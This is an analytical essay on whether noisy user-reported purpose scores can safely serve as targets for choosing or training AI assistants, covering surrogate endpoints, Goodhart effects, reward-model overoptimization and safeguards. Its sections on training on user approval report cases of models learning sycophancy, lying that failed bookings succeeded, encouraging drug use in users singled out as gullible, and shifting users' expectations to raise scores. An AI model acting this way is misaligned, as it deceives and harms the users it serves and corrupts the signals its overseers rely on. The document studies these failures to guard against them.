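Doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial that a treatment can improve a proxy and still worsen the outcome the proxy predicts. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The trial randomised patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs also harmed the heart in ways that measuring irregular beats did not detect.

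The drug torcetrapib is a similar case. In a trial of about 15,000 people, it raised "good" cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 per cent. But 93 people died in the group that took it and 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings do not measure.

People who reflect on their decisions may have more purpose, and engineers can make an assistant ask more reflective questions. But if the questions irritate users or make them doubt every choice, a behaviour score that counts such questions will rise while users' sense of purpose falls.

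Blood pressure varies from patient to patient, but everyone who uses version B gets a model with the same benchmark score. The company therefore cannot test the fourth condition in a trial of A against B, because the score carries the same information as the version.

To test whether a behaviour score predicts effects on purpose, the company would have to compare many versions of its system. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues proposed judging surrogates across many trials by checking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true outcome. The company could do this by scoring the behaviour of ten versions and measuring each version's effect on purpose in a trial. With only ten versions, the estimated correlation would be imprecise, however many users each trial had. If the scores and the effects correlated at 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval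 would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the behaviour score might be an excellent guide or useless.

### Combining several early measures

One surrogate will rarely capture everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several. Their method needs a short experiment and a separate dataset that covers a long enough period to include the final outcome. Researchers use the long-term data to predict the outcome from the early measures, then apply the prediction to everyone in the experiment.

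Suppose the company has followed a group of earlier users for a year. It finds that their purpose at the end, from 1 to 7, is best predicted by their early sense of autonomy, also from 1 to 7, and their score out of 10 on a task done without the assistant:

predicted purpose = 2.5 + 0.30 × autonomy + 0.15 × skill

It then runs a two-week trial of A and B.

| | Autonomy | Skill | Predicted purpose after a year |
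|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 + 1.50 + 0.90 = 4.90 |
| Version B | 5.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 + 1.56 + 0.87 = 4.93 |

B's users feel more autonomous but learn less, and the index puts B ahead by 0.03. Suppose B's users also spend two fewer hours a week with friends, and each hour with friends adds 0.04 points of purpose. B's true effect is then 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05, and the company has picked the wrong version. It could have avoided this if it had thought to measure time with friends as well.

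The method requires that the early measures together satisfy Prentice's fourth condition, and that they predict purpose in the same way in both sets of data. The first requirement may fail even if the assistant has no side effects. People with good jobs may feel both more autonomous and more purposeful. The weight of 0.30 would then partly reflect their jobs, and an assistant that makes people feel more autonomous would add less purpose than the formula predicts. The second requirement may fail if the earlier users had a very different assistant.

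Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data on its participants. Using only employment in the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. This is encouraging, but early employment is an obvious predictor of later employment. The company should probably add an early purpose score to its index too, because that score resembles the final outcome more closely than autonomy or skill does.

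### The early signs proposed for flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues propose a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others) as early signs of flourishing. All three are basic needs in self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest checking whether users move from impulsive wishes to ones they endorse on reflection, and whether they gain skills while the assistant helps them.

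Unlike behaviour scores, these signs describe users. Each user has their own value, which is an important advantage because it lets a company test Prentice's conditions in an ordinary trial. The third condition also has some support. In 2018, Frank Martela, Richard Ryan and Michael Steger reported that autonomy, competence, relatedness and beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, were each associated with meaning in life. Beneficence is missing from the list but would be easy to add. However, associations between people do not show that an assistant which raises one of these feelings also raises purpose later.

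The proposal is weakest on the fourth condition, because an assistant can easily produce the feelings. Flattery makes people feel competent, and a chatbot that professes affection may make them feel connected. The Canadian recruiter who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics would probably have reported feeling very competent. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the affirming AI made users feel better after conversations but left them less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral one did. A company that relied on how users felt after conversations would have chosen the version that was worse for their social satisfaction.

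Skill gained with an assistant's help is harder to fake, provided the company tests people without the assistant. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the loss in the exam. Scores on the assisted practice were therefore a misleading proxy for learning, as the researchers found within the same study by testing pupils without AI.

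An unaided test is a good early measure of competence, but its value for predicting purpose will depend on the skill. Learning to fill in a tax return alone gives somebody some independence but probably no sense of purpose, while a person who learns to repair bicycles may go on to open a workshop. The company would need to follow both people for a year to learn how much weight to give their test scores.

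## Optimisation and the corruption of measures

Suppose the company finds that, among twenty versions of its assistant, those with higher purpose scores leave users with more purpose. That is good evidence for using the score to choose among those twenty, but weaker evidence for training on it. Training will produce versions unlike any of the twenty, and some may score higher for reasons unrelated to purpose.

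The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly a measure fails depends on why it differs from the thing it measures. Chance error may have raised the purpose score of the best-scoring version of an assistant. Part of the score may be gameable, for example if people give generous ratings after being flattered. Or the assistant may change the people answering, so that they rate the same life differently.

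*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's finer division of the ways that optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal. They identify four mechanisms, and call the effect of chance error "regressional". For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that is better than average, but not as good as you would expect from its height. The other three are "extremal", where optimisation leaves the range in which the measure worked, "causal", where raising the measure does not raise the goal, and "adversarial", where somebody manipulates the measure.

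### Picking the best of twenty versions

Suppose the true effects of the twenty versions have an SD of 0.03, measured in SDs of users' scores, and the company releases the version with the highest average score. The highest of twenty draws from a normal curve lies about 1.87 SDs above the mean, on average. With a perfect measure, the chosen version would therefore beat the average version by 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.056 SD. With chance error, the expected true gain is

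1.87 × 0.03 × √(system-level reliability)

The winner's expected true lead is 0.051 SD with 5,000 users per version (a reliability of 0.82) and 0.031 SD with 500 (a reliability of 0.31). With 500 users, the winner appears to lead by 0.10 SD, but about two thirds of that is luck. The company still gains, and will probably gain again if it builds twenty new variants of the winner and chooses among them, so random noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it.

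Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same rule for reward models. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow normal curves, the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by

var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

This fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a better expected result.

Now suppose that the score also rewards flattery. The boost from flattery differs between versions with an SD of 0.06, and it correlates at −0.6 with the true effect because the versions that flatter most tend to help least. Let T be a version's true effect and B its boost, with SDs σ_T and σ_B and a correlation of ρ. The score is S = T + B. Choosing a high S raises T on average only if S and T have a positive covariance, which is

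Cov(T, S) = σ_T² + ρσ_Tσ_B = 0.0009 − 0.00108 = −0.00018

Dividing by σ_T shows that selection lowers the true effect whenever

ρσ_B < −σ_T

In the example, −0.036 is below −0.03, so the condition holds. The expected true gain from picking the best of twenty is 1.87 × Cov(T, S) / SD(S).

| Error in the score | Users per version | Apparent lead of the winner | True lead of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
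| Chance only | 5,000 | 0.062 SD | 0.051 SD |
| Chance only | 500 | 0.101 SD | 0.031 SD |
| Chance and flattery | 500 | 0.123 SD | −0.005 SD |
| Flattery only | Unlimited | 0.090 SD | −0.007 SD |

Collecting more data makes the biased score slightly more harmful, because the company then selects more accurately for the wrong thing. If it repeated the selection ten times with the same spread of versions each time, the score would rise by about 0.9 SD and users' sense of purpose would fall by 0.07 SD.

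Selecting versions with a higher measured effect can lower the true effect only if the bias varies more between versions than the true effect does, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse normally distributed goals and errors that may be correlated. They find that pushing the measure up also pushes the goal up, because they assume the goal varies more than the error. That assumption is doubtful for purpose, since versions of an assistant probably differ very little in their effect on purpose but can differ a lot in tone.

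It is unclear whether the correlation is as bad as −0.6, but Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of an affirming AI suggests that it could be negative. The company can't work out the correlation from the purpose score alone, because that score is only the sum of T and B.

### When rare errors dominate

Even errors unrelated to the true effect can eliminate much of the gain if a few are very large. Suppose one version in a thousand coaches users on how to answer the questionnaire, which raises its score by a full SD but has no effect on their purpose. If the company picks the highest-scoring of twenty versions, the chance that any of them coaches is only 2 per cent, and the expected true gain stays close to 0.055 SD. If it picks from 5,000, the chance is 99.3 per cent. The winner is then almost always a version that coaches, and the expected true gain falls to about 0.033 SD, compared with 0.11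 SD under a perfect measure. The remaining gain comes from choosing the best of the roughly five versions that coach, since they all get the same boost. If some coached far more effectively than others, the winner would usually be the most effective coach, and the gain would shrink towards zero.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a measure's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its level before selection as selection for high scores becomes stricter. This happens because extremely high scores nearly always result from extreme errors. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected true value without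 limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which no purpose questionnaire will ever reach. But this rule applies to heavy-tailed errors, and the sampling error in an average of thousands of answers from 1 to 7 is close to normal. The danger comes from rare tricks like the coaching, and from models that predict users' answers, because those predictions can fall outside that range.

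Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored thousands of texts and also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which is reassuring for these models. But the proof that light tails are safe relies on a reward model's errors being independent of quality, which is probably not true of real reward models.

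### Evidence from reward models

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require asking people to judge a vast number of responses. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 responses and keeping the one the proxy rated highest. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

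They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Normal, independent errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

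*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. So removing one known bias does not guarantee that the model won't learn another.

The most useful newer result for a company with few survey answers comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

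√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra optimisation therefore stops paying once K exceeds about log M. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gain closely followed √log M. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only 40 per cent. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a weak signal by collecting more of it, but encouraging for anyone who has only a little data.

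Aouad and colleagues also added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The gain still followed the same curve, though a little less closely. This is direct evidence against the claim that a noisy signal is useless for training, but it doesn't show that biased signals are safe, because the noise was random. Like Gao and colleagues, they used an AI system in place of people, so neither study includes the mistakes people make about what is good for them.

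### Training on users' approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flattering, added real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so part of the new signal was probably gameable from the start.

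The tests before launch did not reveal the problem because they were too similar to the training signal. OpenAI's user trial, like the training, relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and an assistant that has learned to earn approval will do well on a test of approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

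The case is good evidence that a subjective signal can go wrong in training, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI made several changes in the same update and called its explanation an early assessment. It still describes thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since they usually mean something went wrong.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback by repeatedly training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It did so even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such advice. It picked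 them out by signs that they were gullible or dependent, and treated everyone else normally.

The same thing could happen with a purpose score. Suppose 2 per cent of users are open to a false mission like the Canadian recruiter's, and a mission raises their answers by two points. Giving each of these users a mission would raise the average across all users by 0.04 points, or about 0.036 SD, which is more than the SD of the true differences between versions in the example above. A company that only compares versions might accept this harm by accident, but training on the score would reinforce whatever produces it.

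Williams and colleagues' simulated users were cruder than real ones, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model can learn in training if some users reward harmful behaviour, but it does not show how many real users reward it.

### Changing the person who answers

An assistant can also raise a purpose score by changing what users expect from life. This response shift happened to Paul, whose score rose to 5.5 after his assistant persuaded him to expect less and he dropped his evening course. In a single comparison of versions, such a change would be a side effect. If the company trains on the score, training rewards the assistant for changing users' expectations in this way, and the assistant will do so more often.

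Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. They let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. An engineer must then decide whose judgement to maximise at each step. One option is to use the person's judgement at that moment:

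R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he rates it −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over more than two steps, the system maximises total reward by converting him. A company that surveys users every month and adds up their answers uses this kind of objective.

The obvious alternative, judging everything by the person's original state of mind, θ₀, would catch Paul's case, because by his old standards his life has less purpose than before. But it would also lock in views that a person might rightly outgrow. If Bob had already been a believer at the start, the system would keep feeding him conspiracy theories. By this measure, a man who once cared mostly about his career would gain nothing from an assistant that helped him see how much his family mattered to him.

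Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. They also point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, because Bob's conversion to a conspiracy theory and another person's conversion to a better way of life can be described by the same numbers.

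This difficulty is more serious for purpose than for most targets, because the measure is the user's own judgement of their life, and users often discuss their lives with an assistant. The difficulty doesn't rule out trying to help people find purpose. Carroll and colleagues note that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But friends and teachers don't usually adjust their advice to thousands of people's questionnaire answers, as a system optimised on such a measure would.

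### Recommender systems that learned from surveys

Video platforms have already turned occasional survey answers into a signal for systems that serve billions of people. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until it found that people often clicked on videos they didn't watch. In 2012 it added viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But viewing time was also flawed, since people sometimes regret what they stayed up late to watch. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

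YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so engineers trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. They check its predictions against answers kept out of the training data.

Facebook uses a similar method for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Engineers reduced the ratings to two categories to limit noise and weighted them to correct for people who didn't respond. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings from the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as how likely somebody is to like or share a video.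 Facebook gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

The new model identified people's interests correctly in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 59.5 per cent for the older rule of thumb. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Engineers can therefore optimise a ranking system for survey answers at this scale, even though the answers are sparse, subjective and noisy.

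But we would expect survey ratings to improve after training on the survey even if the videos did people no good. The independent evidence Meta offers is mainly engagement and retention, which are good for Meta but may not be good for users. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) explicitly uses retention as a standard. Its survey question asks whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content, and the researchers tested its validity with psychometric methods, including how well it predicted whether people came back the next day. A question can pass such tests even if it measures something users have no reason to want more of.

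YouTube also found that satisfaction could be the wrong target. Some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so other judgements can override the satisfaction survey. Human evaluators assess how accurate and potentially harmful videos are, and YouTube trains a model to imitate them and demotes the videos it classifies as borderline. After this change in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. A company that trained an AI to increase people's sense of purpose would need a comparable check, because missions based on false beliefs also satisfy the people who have them.

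The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, despite what it says about satisfaction. Arab News reported early concerns that promoting the most gratifying videos could trap viewers in bubbles of misinformation. Both criticisms are hard to assess because the survey is only one of many signals YouTube uses, and the company does not publish how it weights them.

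In these surveys, viewers rate a video they have just watched, so the platform knows what the rating is about. An answer about purpose, by contrast, comes after weeks of conversations, and most of what shaped it happened away from the screen.

### One answer for three months of conversation

The credit-assignment problem can be illustrated by a user who receives 300 responses over three months and then fills in the questionnaire once. If version B raises purpose by 0.05 SD and every response contributes equally, each one adds 0.00017 SD. A trial needs about 6,280 people per arm to detect the whole effect. Detecting the contribution of a single response would take 300² times as many, or about 565 million per arm.

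Training methods can make every response in a successful history slightly more likely, without testing each one separately, and rely on the average over many users to cancel out coincidences. But if a user finds a good job in week six, this reinforces everything the assistant told them over that period, including the bad advice. Anderson and colleagues propose three signals that would deal with the delay between advice and outcome, each with different drawbacks.

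The easiest measure to collect is a set of behavioural markers for single responses, such as whether the assistant invites the user to see another person's perspective, or helps them tolerate uncertainty instead of settling it too early. A judge can score these immediately, so there is no credit-assignment problem. The assistant also can't raise its score by lowering users' standards, because users don't supply the score, an advantage that Anderson and colleagues don't mention. But the markers are surrogates for purpose, and training could easily turn them into mannerisms. An assistant that ended every answer with "How might she see it?" would score well but soon annoy its users. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers must first validate the markers against outcomes that matter. Researchers would have to repeat this validation after training, because a marker that predicted good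 outcomes when assistants used it sparingly may not do so when they use it constantly.

A more expensive option is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each response then earns the change in the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a final purpose score of 4.9 at the start, then 5.0, 4.8 and 5.1 after three responses, and the user finally reports 5.3. The rewards are

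(5.0 − 4.9) + (4.8 − 5.0) + (5.1 − 4.8) + (5.3 − 5.1) = 5.3 − 4.9

The intermediate predictions cancel out. Since the assistant can't affect the starting prediction, it still maximises the final answer, but it gets information after every response. Engineers call this potential-based shaping. As Anderson and colleagues say, it helps with credit assignment but not with deciding what the outcome should be.

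The cancellation depends on the last term. If the user never answers the questionnaire, the total is 5.1 − 4.9, and the assistant is rewarded for raising the value model's prediction. Most users probably won't answer. The company could either train only on those who do, and accept a small and unrepresentative sample, or treat predictions as if they were answers, as the video platforms do. The second option would create another reward model, with the same risk of over-optimisation.

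Comparing whole trajectories is the most expensive of the three methods. Researchers would collect complete histories and train the assistant to prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. They would not have to work out how much each response contributed, and the method tracks what happens to people more closely than the other two. But each label carries almost no information. If B's true advantage is 0.05 SD, a randomly chosen user of B will report more purpose than a randomly chosen user of A only 51.4 per cent of the time. By comparison, the raters who compare single responses for OpenAI agree with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

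Trajectory comparisons are therefore more promising for outcomes close to the conversation, such as whether people regret a decision they discussed with the assistant. For purpose, the company would learn more from each questionnaire by using it to compare versions of the assistant. Value models have the best chance of making delayed answers usable for training, but only if many users answer and the company keeps checking the predictions. Markers are the only one of the three that a company could score today without following up with users, but nobody yet knows whether they lead to purpose.

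### Safeguards

A held-out measure is one that the company never uses in training or to choose between versions. In the flattery example, the winning version appears to lead by 0.09 SD but is 0.007 SD worse than average. Detecting such a small loss would take more than 300,000 users per arm. But the company only has to notice that the expected 0.09 SD gain is missing, and about 1,900 users per arm would be enough for that if the held-out measure responds to purpose as strongly as the score does.

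The held-out measure must have different weaknesses from the training score. YouTube can use its held-out answers to check whether its model predicts ratings accurately, but not whether the ratings are a good guide to anything else. Flattery would be less likely to inflate ratings by users' friends, or scores on a test of what users can do without the assistant. The company must also avoid using the held-out measure to choose between versions of the system, because after enough rounds of selection the measure becomes another target.

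One form of cap limits how far training moves the assistant from its original behaviour, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments this penalty worked much like stopping training early, preventing some over-optimisation but giving no better result at a given distance from the original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a system can raise its average reward enormously by doing something extreme very rarely, which hardly changes its overall behaviour.

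The other form limits the reward itself, which Kwa and colleagues say prevents this kind of failure. If each user's improvement counts for at most half a point, giving false missions to 2 per cent of users raises the average by 0.01 points instead of 0.04. But the assistant also gets little reward for helping somebody find a real vocation. A cap also can't correct a bias that adds a little to everybody's score.

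Adding more objectives helps only if they have different biases. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposes ranking AI products publicly by users' reports after each conversation, and recommends using several metrics to cover each other's weaknesses. If the company averages its flattery-prone score with an unbiased one and has unlimited data, picking the best of twenty raises the true effect by 0.025 SD instead of lowering it by 0.007. But if the second score were as open to flattery as the first, the average's covariance with the true effect would still be −0.00018, and selection would still do harm. Using five questionnaires may therefore be no better than using one if users fill them all in straight after a pleasant chat.

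A weighted sum also lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. OpenAI had several reward signals in April 2025, and adding one more weakened the main one. Anderson and colleagues want developers to set explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, which is safer than subtracting points for them. With such limits, a developer would reject a version that made users lose sleep or friends, however much it raised their purpose scores.

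Fresh surveys can correct a reward model as the assistant moves away from the behaviour it learned from. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds

βd·log k

to the final true reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, and new data do nothing about the part of the loss that comes from random error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

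The assistant may also have already changed the people who give new answers. If Paul fills in a questionnaire every month and reports a 5.5 each time, each new reward model will rate his assistant well. To detect such a change, the company would have to ask him about something other than his sense of purpose, such as why he gave up his evening course.

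## Requirements for each kind of use

No single standard can be right for every use of a measure, including the standard in the objection's third premise, that an engineering target must be neither noisy nor subjective. A company could use the same purpose score to start an investigation, to decide which version of an assistant people get, or to shape everything the assistant tells them, and mistakes do much more harm in some of these uses than in others.

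The table lists five uses, from least to most demanding overall. "E" marks an established convention from statistics or drug trials, and "I" marks an inference from the earlier calculations. Those calculations assume that the company cares about effects of 0.05 SD and that the true effects of different versions have an SD of 0.03.

| Use | Precision | Evidence of validity | Speed | Resistance to gaming | Cost of a wrong decision |
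|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for deterioration | About 6,300 answers a month (I) | Scores fall when people's lives lose direction | Weeks | Low, if nobody earns a reward for good scores | A needless investigation, or harm that goes unnoticed for longer |
| Comparing two versions | 5% significance and 80% power (E); at least 6,280 users per version (I) | Random assignment; neither version changes how people answer | Months | Moderate | Users get a slightly worse version |
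| Blocking a release | 95% interval excludes a loss above a margin fixed in advance (E); margin of 0.05 SD (I) | As above, and a loss of that size matters to people | Before launch | High, because engineers want to pass | A good version arrives late, or a bad one reaches everybody |
| Choosing among many versions | System-level reliability of 0.8, or about 4,500 users per version (I) | Bias varies less between versions than true effects do (I) | Weeks or months per round | High; needs a held-out measure | Small errors add up in one direction |
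| Training directly | Random error matters less if there are many labels; no established threshold | The score still tracks purpose in versions that training creates; no established threshold | Hours or days | Very high | The assistant learns to mislead the users who reward it |

The precision required doesn't rise steadily down the table. Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of their training labels at random and still got most of the gain, while a company comparing two versions needs thousands of answers for one decision. Training needs the most valid measure, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. The premise therefore requires precision in training, where it matters least, and omits resistance to gaming, which matters most there.

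Monitoring is the least demanding use, because the company can start investigating a fall without first proving what caused it. If it surveys a new random sample of 6,300 users every month, it will detect a sudden fall of 0.05 SD about 80 per cent of the time and get a false alarm about once in 40 months. But if it compared each month only with the one before, it could miss a loss of 0.01 SD a month for years, so it should also compare each month with a fixed starting point.

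Before using a trial to block a release, the company must decide whether the trial has to show harm or rule it out. It could block version B only if B is significantly worse than A, or release B only if the trial rules out a loss of purpose greater than 0.05 SD. With 500 users per version, the first rule has an 88 per cent chance of releasing a version that lowers purpose by 0.05 SD, and the second has an 88 per cent chance of blocking a version exactly as good as A. With 6,280 users per version, both error rates fall to 20 per cent. In a small trial, the choice of rule therefore matters more than the data, and the company should base it on which mistake is worse. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, delaying a release by a few weeks usually does less harm than releasing a worse version.

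### Patient-reported outcomes in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts patients' own reports of pain, nausea or fatigue as evidence that a drug works. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) explains how companies should choose and justify the questionnaires that collect these reports. Its recommendations are nonbinding and cover medical products, not ordinary chat assistants. But they come from a regulator that has to make high-stakes decisions based on subjective scores.

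A drug company must first state what a questionnaire's score measures and which people, trial and analysis the score is for. It then gives evidence for a set of claims, of which the FDA lists eight, though some cases need fewer or more. One is that the questionnaire covers every important part of what it measures, which the FDA used to call content validity. Others are that patients understand the questions as intended, and that neither measurement error nor some unrelated influence dominates the scores. The FDA sets no minimum reliability. It asks for more evidence where there is more doubt, and accepts less for exploratory use in an early trial than for use in a decisive trial.

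The greatest doubt about a purpose questionnaire is probably how people understand the questions. The FDA recommends cognitive interviews, in which people explain what they took each question to mean and how they arrived at their answer. An AI company could use a few dozen of these interviews to find out whether users take "purpose" to mean a career, a faith or just being busy.

The FDA allows a claim on a drug's label only if it fits what the questionnaire can measure. By that standard, the AI company could say that B's users feel more purpose, but not that they flourish. The FDA also discourages proxy reports, in which somebody else answers as if they were the patient, and prefers observers to report what they can see. The students' friends gave proxy reports when they filled in the Meaning in Life Questionnaire as they thought the student would, which may partly explain why their ratings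 agreed so weakly with the students' own.

A drug's effect can be statistically significant but too small for patients to care about. In a draft companion document, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), the FDA therefore asks companies to work out what difference in scores patients would find meaningful. The usual method uses an anchor, a separate question whose answers are easy to interpret. The AI company could ask users whether their sense of direction is much weaker, a little weaker, the same, a little stronger or much stronger than three months ago. If those who answer "a little stronger" have typically gained 0.6 points on the questionnaire, 0.6 is one estimate of the smallest important difference.

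The FDA recommends several anchors and a range of estimates, because patients disagree about what matters. It does not accept a fraction of the standard deviation as the only basis, because a figure calculated this way does not reflect patients' views. It also warns that people asked how much they have changed may instead report how they feel now.

When a company rescales a questionnaire with several items, the FDA wants the meaningful difference to be at least as large as a one-step change on one item. If the score is the average of five items, such a change moves it by 0.2 points, twice the gap between A's 5.0 and B's 5.1. B's effect could still matter, because an average gain of 0.1 might mean that one user in ten gained a full point. The company therefore needs one threshold for a change that matters to a person and another for a difference between averages that matters to its decision.

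The company might try to connect the two by counting the users who gained at least one point. But suppose B adds exactly 0.1 points to everybody's score, and scores also change for other reasons with an SD of 0.85 points. Then about 12 in 100 users of A and between 14 and 15 in 100 users of B will gain a point or more. The company could announce that B brought a meaningful improvement to an extra 2 or 3 per cent of users, although nobody gained more than 0.1 points from it. The FDA generally prefers to analyse the full scores, and accepts a cut-off mainly when it marks a clearly defined state, such as having no symptoms.

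### Standards for health questionnaires

COSMIN (Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments), which is run by an international group of researchers, publishes numerical criteria, unlike the FDA. In the version by Prinsen and colleagues (2018), a questionnaire needs a retest reliability of at least 0.70, and the smallest change it can detect must be smaller than the smallest change that matters. Researchers should also predict how scores will relate to other measures, and at least 75 per cent of the results should match the predictions. Reviewers assess content validity first, and if there is high-quality evidence that a questionnaire lacks it, they do not consider that questionnaire further.

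The presence scale of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire has a one-month retest correlation of 0.70, which is right at the limit for reliability. Only 70 students took the retest, so the true correlation could be above or below the limit. The scale would clearly fail the second criterion if the company used it to follow individuals, because the smallest detectable change in one person is 1.7 points and the important change might be 0.6. For the average of 5,000 people, the smallest detectable change is 1.7/√5,000, or about 0.02 points, so the scale would probably pass.

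COSMIN also treats the ability to detect change as a form of validity, so researchers have to show that scores rise in the people and by the amounts they predicted, not just that scores rise a lot after treatment. This protects against a questionnaire that responds strongly to the wrong thing. But COSMIN's criteria rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to raise the score for its own sake, so a questionnaire could meet all of them and still be a dangerous training signal.

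### Official statistics and government spending

Governments use subjective scores mainly to describe populations. The OECD says the scores can be used to monitor trends, give early warning of problems such as poor health, and help design and evaluate policies. In its 2025 guidelines, it asks survey designers to use its questions without changing the wording or answer scale, so that results remain comparable. A company that reworded the question on whether life feels worthwhile, to suit its product, would lose that comparability.

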